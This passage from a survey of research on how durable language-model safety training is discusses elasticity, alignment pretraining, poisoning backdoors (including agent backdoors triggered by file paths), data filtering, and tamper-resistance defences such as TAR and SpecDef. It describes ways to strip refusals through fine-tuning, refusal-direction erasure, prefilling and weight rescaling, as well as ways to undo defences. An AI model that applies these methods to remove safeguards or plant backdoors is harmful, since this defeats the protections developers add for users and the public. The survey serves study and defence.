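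Until someone runs that comparison, the evidence supports only a limited claim about redundancy. Training can make refusal survive the removal of thousands of neurons, even when the attacker can identify them, but no one has shown that this protects a downloaded model from someone who can retrain it. The benefit is clearer for a company that keeps its weights secret, because its users can attack only through prompts. Coalson and Hong tested five models against six kinds of hostile prompt. The average success rate was between 11% and 48%, depending on the model, before their training and less than 5% on every model afterwards. The training in Addition by Subtraction also made such prompts less successful, although it included none of them.

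## Whether more training examples make a value harder to corrupt

Spreading refusal over more of the network is one way to make it robust, and training on more examples might be another. A rule in a prompt is a single sentence, while a learned constraint comes from thousands or millions of examples, so a few bad examples should have little effect on it. However, fine-tuning on just ten examples undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, which is evidence against the simplest version of this idea. Chatbots learn to refuse late in training, though, and from little data compared with the text used in pretraining. A value might be much harder to remove if the model learned it earlier or from far more examples.

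### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a behaviour's durability depends on the share of training data devoted to it. They use "elasticity" to mean a fine-tuned model's tendency to revert towards what it learned in pretraining.

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a token with probability p can store it in −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three. The compression rate of a dataset is

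γ = compressed length / original length

A lower rate means the model fits the data better. Training a language model lowers this rate because the training loss adds up the same logarithms.

Now take three datasets: a large one for pretraining (D₁), a much smaller one for alignment (D₂), and a still smaller disturbance, such as an attacker's examples. As the disturbance grows, the model's fit to the other two datasets changes. Ji and colleagues derive a relation between the two changes:

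change in γ₂ / change in γ₁ ≈ constant × (size of D₁ / size of D₂)

The disturbance changes the fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end. The same force passes through both, so if one is 1,000 times stiffer, a pull that stretches it by a millimetre stretches the other by a metre.

Suppose the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data and the constant is 1. A disturbance that adds 0.001 bits per token to the pretraining text then adds 1 bit per token to the alignment text. The first change makes a typical token 0.07% less likely, which no test of general ability would detect. The second halves the probability of each token, so a ten-token refusal becomes about 1,000 times less likely. Fine-tuning attacks have produced much the same pattern, removing refusals while leaving abilities nearly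 intact.

The proof assumes that the datasets are independent of one another and that the probabilities of different texts follow the same heavy-tailed distribution (a Pareto distribution) in each. Ji and colleagues consider that distribution the main weakness of their theory. More importantly for an attack, the proof also assumes that the model fits all three datasets together, each in proportion to its size. A real attacker's examples come last, when the model no longer trains on the earlier data, so they can have far more influence than their share of the data. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a rise in the "normalised" compression rate, which its theorem uses, means a better fit or a worse one. The law is therefore more reliable about the relative size of the two changes than about their direction.

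### How fast models spring back

Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. In one, they fine-tuned base models in three stages and saved a snapshot after each. Training later snapshots on answers from earlier ones gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The gap was sometimes wide (0.167 against 0.235) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The lower loss might only mean that the earlier snapshots gave more predictable answers.

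In the other experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then, as an adversary might, on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. The scores dropped quickly at first and then levelled off. Models that had seen more safe or positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that more examples protect a value, and with the comparison with springs, in which more alignment data should make a stiffer spring. Ji and colleagues explain that the models with the most safety training had moved furthest from their pretrained state and so had the strongest tendency to return. That could explain the faster fall, but it does not obviously explain why those models ended up below the others.

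Larger models and models with more pretraining sprang back faster. Models that had first learned to write negative reviews also sprang back when trained on positive ones, so elasticity preserves whatever pretraining taught, good or bad.

Fine-tuning on harmless data provides separate evidence for elasticity. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers by the size of the gradient each one produced, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 3,000 of them at a time. Training on the examples with the largest gradients left the model closer to its pretrained state than training on those with medium-sized gradients. It also raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 18.4%, compared with 5.8% for the medium-gradient examples. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

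The large gradients came mostly from tasks that call for very short answers, which clash with a chatbot's wordy style. Some of the return to the pretrained state may therefore be a change of style that also reduces safety. Guo and colleagues found no such difference between groups of harmless examples, but they had sorted them by conflict with safety rather than by gradient size.

### A value taught during pretraining

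If elasticity explains why safety training is fragile, an obvious remedy is to teach the value during pretraining, so that springing back preserves it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried this with models of 6.9 billion weights. They trained four versions on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI:

- One version learned from ordinary web text.
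- One learned from web text without most of its discussion of AI.
- One also read about AIs that behave badly.
- One also read about AIs that face a tempting chance to deceive people or gain power, and turn it down.

Other language models wrote the added documents, which included news articles, research papers and science fiction. These documents made up about 1% of the training data, or roughly 7.5 million for each of the two versions that received them.

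The researchers then had the models choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The version trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the version whose training included documents about well-behaved AIs chose it 9% of the time. On 1,503 further questions, for which nobody had written matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing discussion of AI from the training text helped less, with rates of 31% and 22% on the two sets. Including documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate on the first set to 51% but made no difference on the second.

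All four versions then went through the same post-training, which used about 4 billion tokens and included 150,000 safety examples. With a system prompt specifying a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the version trained on text about well-behaved AIs still chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text.

Using eleven times as much text from these documents lowered the misalignment rate by only two percentage points. In a comparison of different timings, Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of the documents in only the last 1% of base training, and the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%. When they spread 5.5 billion tokens over the whole of training, the rate was 13.2%.

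To test durability, Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Misalignment rates stayed about where post-training had left them, and the researchers reported no sign of the elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe.

The version trained on ordinary web text is the important case in this test. It improved through post-training, so elasticity should have returned it towards its worse pretrained state, but this did not happen. The version with the added documents is a weaker test of elasticity because it learned the value during pretraining, so elasticity would have preserved that value.

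The test was also mild, because programming exercises have little to do with whether an AI should deceive its developers, and the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions. In the Alpaca experiments, other harmless data weakened refusals considerably. But those experiments measured how a model responds to a harmful request, while Tice and colleagues measured which of two actions it picks in a hypothetical situation.

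The value learned from millions of examples lasted through two long rounds of training with other aims, but it did not reliably withstand training that pushed against it. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four versions on bad advice in a narrow area, of the kind that causes emergent misalignment. Every version became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mixture was consistently better than the others.

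Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, and all were far smaller than current commercial models. The added documents lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by two to four points.

### A value taught with 3,000 documents

In a smaller experiment, a value added through training faded even under further training that was harmless. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a model learns from further documents. They chose compassion for animals because ordinary safety training includes little about it, which makes the effect of new data easier to see. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 artificial documents, such as institutional reports, that presented concern for animals as a normal part of good decision-making. For comparison, they trained another copy on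 a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

Both copies then learned from ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. Another language model graded their answers to 26 questions about animal welfare.

| Unrelated examples seen afterwards | Score after learning from documents | Score after learning from questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
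| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The copy trained on documents lost 29 points over the first 2,500 unrelated examples. After 5,000, the difference between the two copies was small and no longer statistically significant, because the other copy had improved by ten points. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect the improvement had to do with the format of the training examples rather than with animals. Since both copies had learned from compassionate material, their similar scores do not show that the value had disappeared.

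In another experiment, training on documents about animal welfare also made a model more compassionate towards people than training on documents about urban density did. That difference persisted through later fine-tuning, so part of what the model learned may have been more durable than its scores on animal welfare suggest.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh propose that the order of training explains why their result differs from Tice and colleagues' result. They added documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, whereas Tice and colleagues started from base models. However, one of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's own experiments also started from a base model, and ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced that model's compassion scores too.

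The number of documents is at least as plausible an explanation. Tice and colleagues used about 2,500 times as many. Their post-training also included safety examples, which may have reinforced the value, while the later training of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's model didn't involve animals. An experiment that varied the number of documents and the order of training separately could show which explanation is right. Neither explanation bears directly on tampering, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested only harmless training.

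### Variety, and traces that survive reversal

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an account in which the variety of the examples matters as well as their number. Let s be the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer. In the simplest version of their theory, a step of fine-tuning changes s by an amount proportional to

s(1 − s) × [(1 − s)N₋ − sN₊ + F]

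F is the push from the new training data. It is positive if the data favours acceptable answers and negative if it favours unacceptable ones. N₊ measures how narrow the model's range of acceptable answers is, and N₋ does the same for unacceptable ones. N₊ and N₋ are sums of squared probabilities, so each equals 1 if the model always answers in the same way and 0.1 if it divides its probability evenly among ten ways of answering.

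Suppose a model answers acceptably 90% of the time, its unacceptable answers have a narrowness of 0.1, and the new data is unrelated to safety, so F is about zero.

- If the acceptable answers are varied, with a narrowness of 0.1, the bracket equals 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.08.
- If the model always refuses in the same words, the bracket equals 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.89.

The pull away from safe behaviour is about eleven times as strong in the second case, even though both models look equally safe at the start.

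Huang and colleagues tested this by training models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. The models trained on more varied answers became safer and lost that safety more slowly when retrained on either unsafe answers or harmless instructions from Alpaca. The length of the original safety training made little difference. In another experiment, models quickly returned to their starting level under unsafe training, however many steps of safety training they had received.

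Such a reversal is not complete, however. Huang and colleagues taught models a behaviour, reversed it, and then taught it again. They began the third stage from models whose scores had fallen back to about the original level, but those with longer training in the first stage relearned the behaviour faster. Elasticity does not explain this, because it describes only the pull towards the pretrained state and not what remains of earlier fine-tuning.

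The trace could help a company repair a model after someone has tampered with it. It does not restrain a person who has removed the safeguards from a downloaded copy and doesn't want them back. It can also help an attacker, because bad behaviour leaves the same kind of trace. Huang and colleagues trained emergent misalignment out of a model, but a few steps of malicious fine-tuning brought it back. Testing the model's behaviour would not have revealed this weakness.

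The experiments agree with the theory but don't directly measure the forces it describes, and the theory covers only fine-tuning with limited data. Still, the experiments are unusual in comparing hostile and harmless retraining on the same models. In both cases, variety slowed the loss of safety but didn't prevent it.

### Poisoning with 250 documents

An attacker who can only plant text in a model's training data has less power than one who can retrain the finished model. The planted documents are mixed with a vast number of good ones, so good examples should outweigh bad ones most easily here. Earlier studies assumed this and gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

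In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that far fewer poisoned documents were enough. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model saw about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models saw far more clean text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

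The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model a simple backdoor, which was to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the phrase as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

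More clean data gave no protection here, probably because almost none of it concerned the trigger. A document about plumbing doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so training on it hardly changes how the model responds to that phrase. Clean examples can counteract poisoned ones only where both affect the same behaviour, and an attacker can choose a trigger that no clean example covers. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned examples.

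The researchers also poisoned the later training of a model with 6.9 billion weights so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The result again depended on the number of poisoned examples. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the poisoned data into training.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Raising the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well the attack worked, and GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly. However, they always included the same number of refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated data does not weaken the attack, but they did not test whether adding many more refusals would.

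### What later studies add

Some kinds of poisoning depend on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than on a fixed number. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an attack on fine-tuning data that gives a model a particular sentiment about a subject such as Catholicism. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000. Clean examples may weaken a general attitude more than they weaken a reaction to a rare phrase. Damage to a model's overall quality also seems to depend on the percentage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models the loss of quality on clean text as a power of the poisoned share of the data, with an exponent that varies with the model and the stage of training.

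Making a model produce gibberish also doesn't show that an attacker could plant something more harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as bypassing safeguards. Souly and colleagues had not tested whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues took up both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them poisoned, and then post-trained each model on clean data to make it an agent that carries out commands on a computer. When triggered, the backdoor made the agent run a command the attacker chose. One trigger was a string that almost never occurs in normal text, so an attacker would have to place it where the agent would read it. The other was a kind of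 file path that could occur naturally on the victim's machine. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts succeeded after all the post-training, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned.

| Model size | Rare string | Ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion weights | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Clean post-training made the backdoor usable instead of removing it. The success rate was low after pretraining and rose once the model had learned the format in which agents work. Two further stages of clean training left the success rate for the largest model with the file path almost unchanged. The larger models were more vulnerable, although all three sizes were trained on the same amount of clean text.

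This attack used 100 million tokens of poisoned text (0.1% of the data), far more than the roughly 420,000 tokens in 250 of the documents used in the gibberish attack. When Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the attack still sometimes succeeded on the largest model. They set the amount of poison as a share of a fixed quantity of data, so their results do not show whether a constant number of documents would also be enough to produce this more complex behaviour in models trained on more text.

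Getting documents into the training data is a separate obstacle. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted on a web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training collection. At that rate, an attacker would need to plant text on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the collection. According to the paper, this is feasible with automation.

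Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. This advantage depends on the defender knowing what to look for. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on capability tests and almost never ran the attacker's command without the trigger.

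## Safeguards built to survive retraining

A few hundred planted documents can add a behaviour to a model during pretraining. A developer can also leave documents out so that the model never learns something dangerous, or train the model as usual and then alter it so that further training works poorly. Both strategies matter most for models whose weights anyone can download.

If a model lacks a fact, its security doesn't depend on opacity, because nobody can extract that fact from the weights, however good the tools for reading networks become. A model that is merely hard to train may still contain what the attacker wants, and then the protection lasts only until somebody finds a way around the obstacle.

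### Leaving knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove most material related to biological weapons. They tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test about biology that is related to such weapons but harmless in itself.

They filtered the text in two stages. A language model first drew up a list of keywords from about 24,000 scientific documents on the subject. A second, smaller model then checked whether each training document with at least two keywords was about the subject. About 92% of documents never reached the second stage, so the filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every document with at least two keywords, which was 8.42% of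 the main collection. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so those using filtered data trained on some of the remaining text twice.

The filtered models scored much lower on a test of the subject. On a version in which the model rates each answer separately, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models resisted this training, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps. One safeguard they compared, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles,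 while the same training left the filtered models as ignorant as before. This fits the idea of elasticity, because a filtered model has no earlier, more knowledgeable state to return to.

The researchers don't consider 10,000 steps a lot, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands at little extra cost. The researchers expect good training material to be harder to get, noting that the WMDP tests and document collections cost more than $200,000 to make. But nobody knows how good an attacker's material would have to be.

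Filtering fails when the attacker supplies the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, both filtered and unfiltered models answered well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, so filtering and circuit breaking together defended against more attacks than either did alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

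This failure is less serious than it looks if the attacker has to find the right passage first, since a person who has found it can also read it. It is more serious if an AI agent can search the web by itself and combine what it finds. The same property could even be useful to a company that keeps its weights secret, because the company could train a model without certain knowledge and give only trusted users access to a database that contains it.

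The researchers also tried training the filtered models on false information. They had another language model rewrite the scientific documents with errors and mixed these into the last part of training. The false documents slowed later learning slightly at best, and often raised the filtered models' test scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text resembling real biology helped the models pick the right answers even though its content was wrong.

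### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering pretraining data seems to work much less well for behaviours, such as refusing to help with a crime, than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other projects that filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked models from one of these projects and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

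The teams behind those projects had suggested that a model needs to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because filtering worked for biology. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering's success depends on how much precise information a behaviour requires. A scientific fact is specific and appears in only a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. Being rude, or going along with a request, requires no particular fact, and a model can learn either from almost any text.

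This is a hypothesis, but it agrees with the fine-tuning attacks on refusal. Ten examples can teach a chatbot to comply because it already knows how to answer, but they could not teach it a thousand facts it has never seen. So the most durable safeguard researchers have found limits what a person gains by removing the constraint, rather than protecting the constraint itself. It works only for subjects the developer was willing to leave out for everyone.

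### How long ignorance lasts

Later experiments suggest that abilities limited by filtering the training data are sometimes much easier to restore. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary language. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving those proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and one such run cost about $50. Restoring performance took more computing power for larger models.

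Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. To make the model even worse at medicine, they followed every 50 ordinary pretraining steps with one step that changed the weights to raise, rather than lower, its error on some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical research text an attacker needed to make each model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model did.

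| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, although the suppression was gentler in the largest model. Suppressing the knowledge after pretraining helped far less. At the largest size, a common method of doing this required only about 1.5 times as many tokens as filtering alone.

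Even two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 305 million. These figures measure different things, because a model can probably learn to predict medical prose partly by picking up its vocabulary and style, while a test question requires a fact. Glarou and Jaggi also tested medical questions, over a longer attack. The suppressed model continued to score lower than the one with filtering alone, but by the end it scored no lower than a model trained with a finer filter that removed individual medical words.

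### Rehearsing the attack

The second strategy began with methods that developers apply to a finished model, two of which became standard points of comparison. Representation noising, which Rosati and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful text looks like random noise, leaving little information that an attacker's training could use. In tamper-resistant training (TAR), from Tamirisa and colleagues, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the original so that a copy would learn less from the same attack.

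Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, write the general form of such a rehearsal as

loss = L(θ) + λR(θ′)

θ is the model's weights, and θ′ is the weights after a simulated attack. L is low when the model is useful and safe as released, R is low when the simulated attack has failed, and λ sets how much R counts. The weakness is that θ′ reflects only the attack the developer chose to simulate. The developer acts once, before release, and an attacker can then examine the result and choose a different attack.

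Zloczower and colleagues recount that when Qi and other researchers repeated the original tests of both methods, changing just the random seed, training program, schedule or set of examples could overturn the original conclusions. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was delicate and took a lot of computation, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

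Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens if the attacker keeps training the model. They applied six other defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, once at each of three learning rates (the learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step). In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in some runs the model became harmful only as it lost other abilities.

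The learning rate matters as much as how long an attacker retrains the model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retrained protected models at several learning rates until the models scored 60% on WMDP-Bio. The filtered model in the table comes from *Deep Ignorance*, and the others are versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Score before the attack | Steps to 60% at the attacker's best learning rate | Result at the lowest rate reported |
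|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48% | 10 | 60% after 93 steps |
| Representation noising | 33% | 30 | 47% after 510 steps |
| TAR | 29% | 66 | 31% after 510 steps |
| Filtered pretraining data | 41% | 126 | 48% after 510 steps |

Someone who tried only the lowest rate would conclude that TAR works very well. The results for the filtered model are harder to reconcile with the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues reported. Steps can differ in the amount and kind of text they use, and the test itself may explain part of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the full test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A model can therefore gain points on the full test by learning how multiple-choice questions work. O'Brien and colleagues had also warned that other attacks might succeed where theirs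 failed.

An attacker may not need to train the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that TAR and similar methods leave most of the harmful knowledge in place. In its tests, erasing the refusal direction or writing the start of the model's answer succeeded 16% to 97% of the time, against models that had complied less than 10% of the time. By contrast, nobody has tested the neuron-level defences against fine-tuning.

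### Tiny steps

In 2026, Domenic Rosati, who had led the work on representation noising, and his colleagues asked what determines how fast any network can learn, rather than rehearsing attacks. They considered three ways to slow training down. The first was to trap the attacker's training in a bad spot from which no small change leads to an improvement, but such spots are rare in large networks and very hard to find. The second was to move the weights further from where the attacker wants them, but a pretrained model starts close to almost any fine-tuning goal, and attempts to increase the distance have not worked. The remaining option was to use curvature.

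Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as a weight changes. Where curvature is high, the loss is like a narrow valley, and a long step towards the bottom lands higher up on the other side, so training has to take shorter steps than it could in a wide valley. The simplest form of training uses one learning rate for every weight, so the direction with the highest curvature limits the steps in all the others.

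Suppose an attacker needs to move two parameters, a and b, from 0 to 1, and the loss is

L = ½(a − 1)² + ½(b − 1)²

The curvature is 1 in both directions. With a learning rate of 1, a single step takes both parameters to their targets.

Before releasing the model, the defender now stores u = a/1000 in place of a, and adds a later stage that multiplies by 1,000. Every output stays the same. But a small change in u now has a thousand times the effect, and the loss in terms of the stored numbers is

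L = ½(1000u − 1)² + ½(b − 1)²

- The curvature for u is 1,000², or one million. For b it is still 1.
- Each step multiplies the error in u by 1 − 1,000,000η, where η is the learning rate. This shrinks the error only if η is below two millionths. At a learning rate of 0.01, the error grows 9,999-fold with every step.
- At a learning rate of one millionth, u reaches its target immediately, but b closes only a millionth of its remaining distance at each step. After a million steps it still has 37% of the way to go, and getting within 1% takes about 4.6 million steps.

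The best training method that uses only gradients reduces this slowdown. Its guaranteed number of steps grows with the square root of the curvature, so it would need about a thousand times as many steps here instead of a million.

Rosati and colleagues call their version of this defence spectral deformation (SpecDef). In a real layer, the weights form a large grid that amplifies some patterns of input more than others. SpecDef picks a few layers, stretches the patterns they amplify most, and inserts a neighbouring layer that shrinks them back by the same factor. This takes less than 15 seconds on a model with 20 billion weights. Even with very large stretches, scores on general tests changed by about a point at most.

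With a strong enough stretch, retraining Llama 3.1 8B at any of the tested learning rates ruined the model before it recovered the missing knowledge. At still lower rates, the updates would be too small to have any effect. Three training methods that adjust for curvature also failed against the strongest stretches. Weak stretches, however, may speed up an attack because they enlarge the gradients.

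SpecDef also blocks harmless training. A hospital could run the protected model but could not adapt it to its own records. Since adapting a model is one of the main reasons to download its weights, few developers would accept this limit for a general-purpose release.

### Undoing the stretch

In the two-parameter example, an attacker who notices the extra stage can delete it and multiply u by 1,000, which returns the curvature to 1 and makes training as fast as before. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef has the same weakness, because an attacker could merge the inserted layers with their neighbours. In their tests, cruder ways to undo the defence, scaling the weights down or storing them less precisely, broke the model. The attacker therefore needs to understand how the defence rearranged the network's arithmetic, but not what any part of the network means.

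Hiding the stretch more cleverly would not rescue the approach, as the paper goes on to prove. Its first result is that, under standard assumptions about a network's other components, a defender can raise the curvature without limit only through the grids of weights. The second result gives the price of undoing this. Let M be the largest stretch in a network of n layers. By adding at most (k − 1)n simple layers, an attacker can reduce the largest stretch to

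M^(1/k)

With k = 3, for example, a stretch of one million becomes three stretches of 100, since 100 × 100 × 100 is a million, and training still works with stretches of 100. If the defender squares the stretch, the attacker only has to double k. An attacker can therefore undo a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, with an overhead that grows linearly with the size of the model.

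The increases in model size and training time are noticeable but manageable. The researchers stretched every layer of a small chatbot with 360 million weights and then restored its ability to learn. This required a model about four times as large when the stretch was 100,000, six times as large at one million and ten times as large at ten million. In the last case, a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

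The theorem covers only defences that slow the attacker down without making the goal unreachable. Rosati and colleagues conclude that future work needs a different kind of method, and suggest looking at hardware checks and cryptography.

The researchers also distinguish two situations that people often confuse. In the "safety regime", the danger is that ordinary fine-tuning will weaken the safeguards by accident, as training on harmless instructions has done. In the "security regime", somebody is deliberately trying to remove them. An obstacle that takes a few times more computing power to overcome can be worth having in the safety regime. In the security regime, it stops people without much skill or money, but the researchers say it would not stop a state that wanted help with weapons. SpecDef is a blunt tool even in the safety regime, since it prevents accidents by preventing fine-tuning.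 Its designers hope that later versions can block some kinds of training and allow others.

### Rescaling a filtered model

Rescaling also complicates the evidence for filtering. If a network can become slower or faster to train without any change in its outputs, a slow attack doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, applied this argument to the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They multiplied one set of weights in each model by a constant and divided a matching set by the same constant, which left the outputs unchanged. They then trained each version three times, for 293 steps each time. The table gives the median number of steps a model took to score 60% on its training examples, and its final accuracy on questions it had not trained on.

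| Model | Steps to 60% on training examples | Final accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 125 | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as published | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 42.7% |

In the last row, a trivial change made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had read all the text that the filter removes. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the models happen to store their weights.

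The results don't fully support that claim. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model still finished six points behind the published unfiltered one. With three runs each and a spread of two to five points, the gap could be real or due to chance. The attack was also far shorter than 10,000 steps, and it used plain gradient descent, for which rescaling has its full effect. The experiment does show that a developer can't measure tamper resistance by attacking the weights only in their published form. An attacker can first rescale a model in a single pass over some of its weights, so the relevant measure is how long it takes to retrain the version that retrains fastest.

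The same paper argues that no measure of missing information can guarantee slow learning. Suppose a model receives x, which is either 1 or −1, and outputs ax, where the right answer is x. The model starts with a = 0, so it always outputs 0 and its answers contain no information about x. The loss is ½(a − 1)² and the gradient at the start is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 takes a to 1 and makes every answer correct.

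The example rules out a general guarantee, but it is a special case. The model already receives the answer as its input and needs only one number changed to perform perfectly. A model that lacks a thousand unrelated facts has to learn each of them from the attacker's data. Filtering out knowledge of that kind probably does make an attack harder, although nobody can yet say by how much.

### Gradients that mislead

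Researchers who protect image classifiers went through a similar cycle some years earlier. They were defending against adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers find these changes by following the gradient of the error with respect to the image, and many defences of the time worked by making that gradient useless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that this gave little protection. They bypassed seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year.

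The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the three types of obfuscated gradient that Athalye and colleagues identified. A defence can shatter the gradient by including a step that has no correct gradient, randomise it by altering the network or the image at random each time, or pass the image through so many rounds of calculation that the gradient explodes or vanishes. In all three cases, the harmful images still existed, but the usual way of finding them had stopped working. Athalye and colleagues developed a way around each type and advised against relying on any method that stops only attacks by gradient descent.

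Unlike these defences, SpecDef has correct gradients, and only their scale causes trouble. But the same objection applies, because the weights the attacker wants still exist a short distance away, and the defence only disables the usual way of reaching them.

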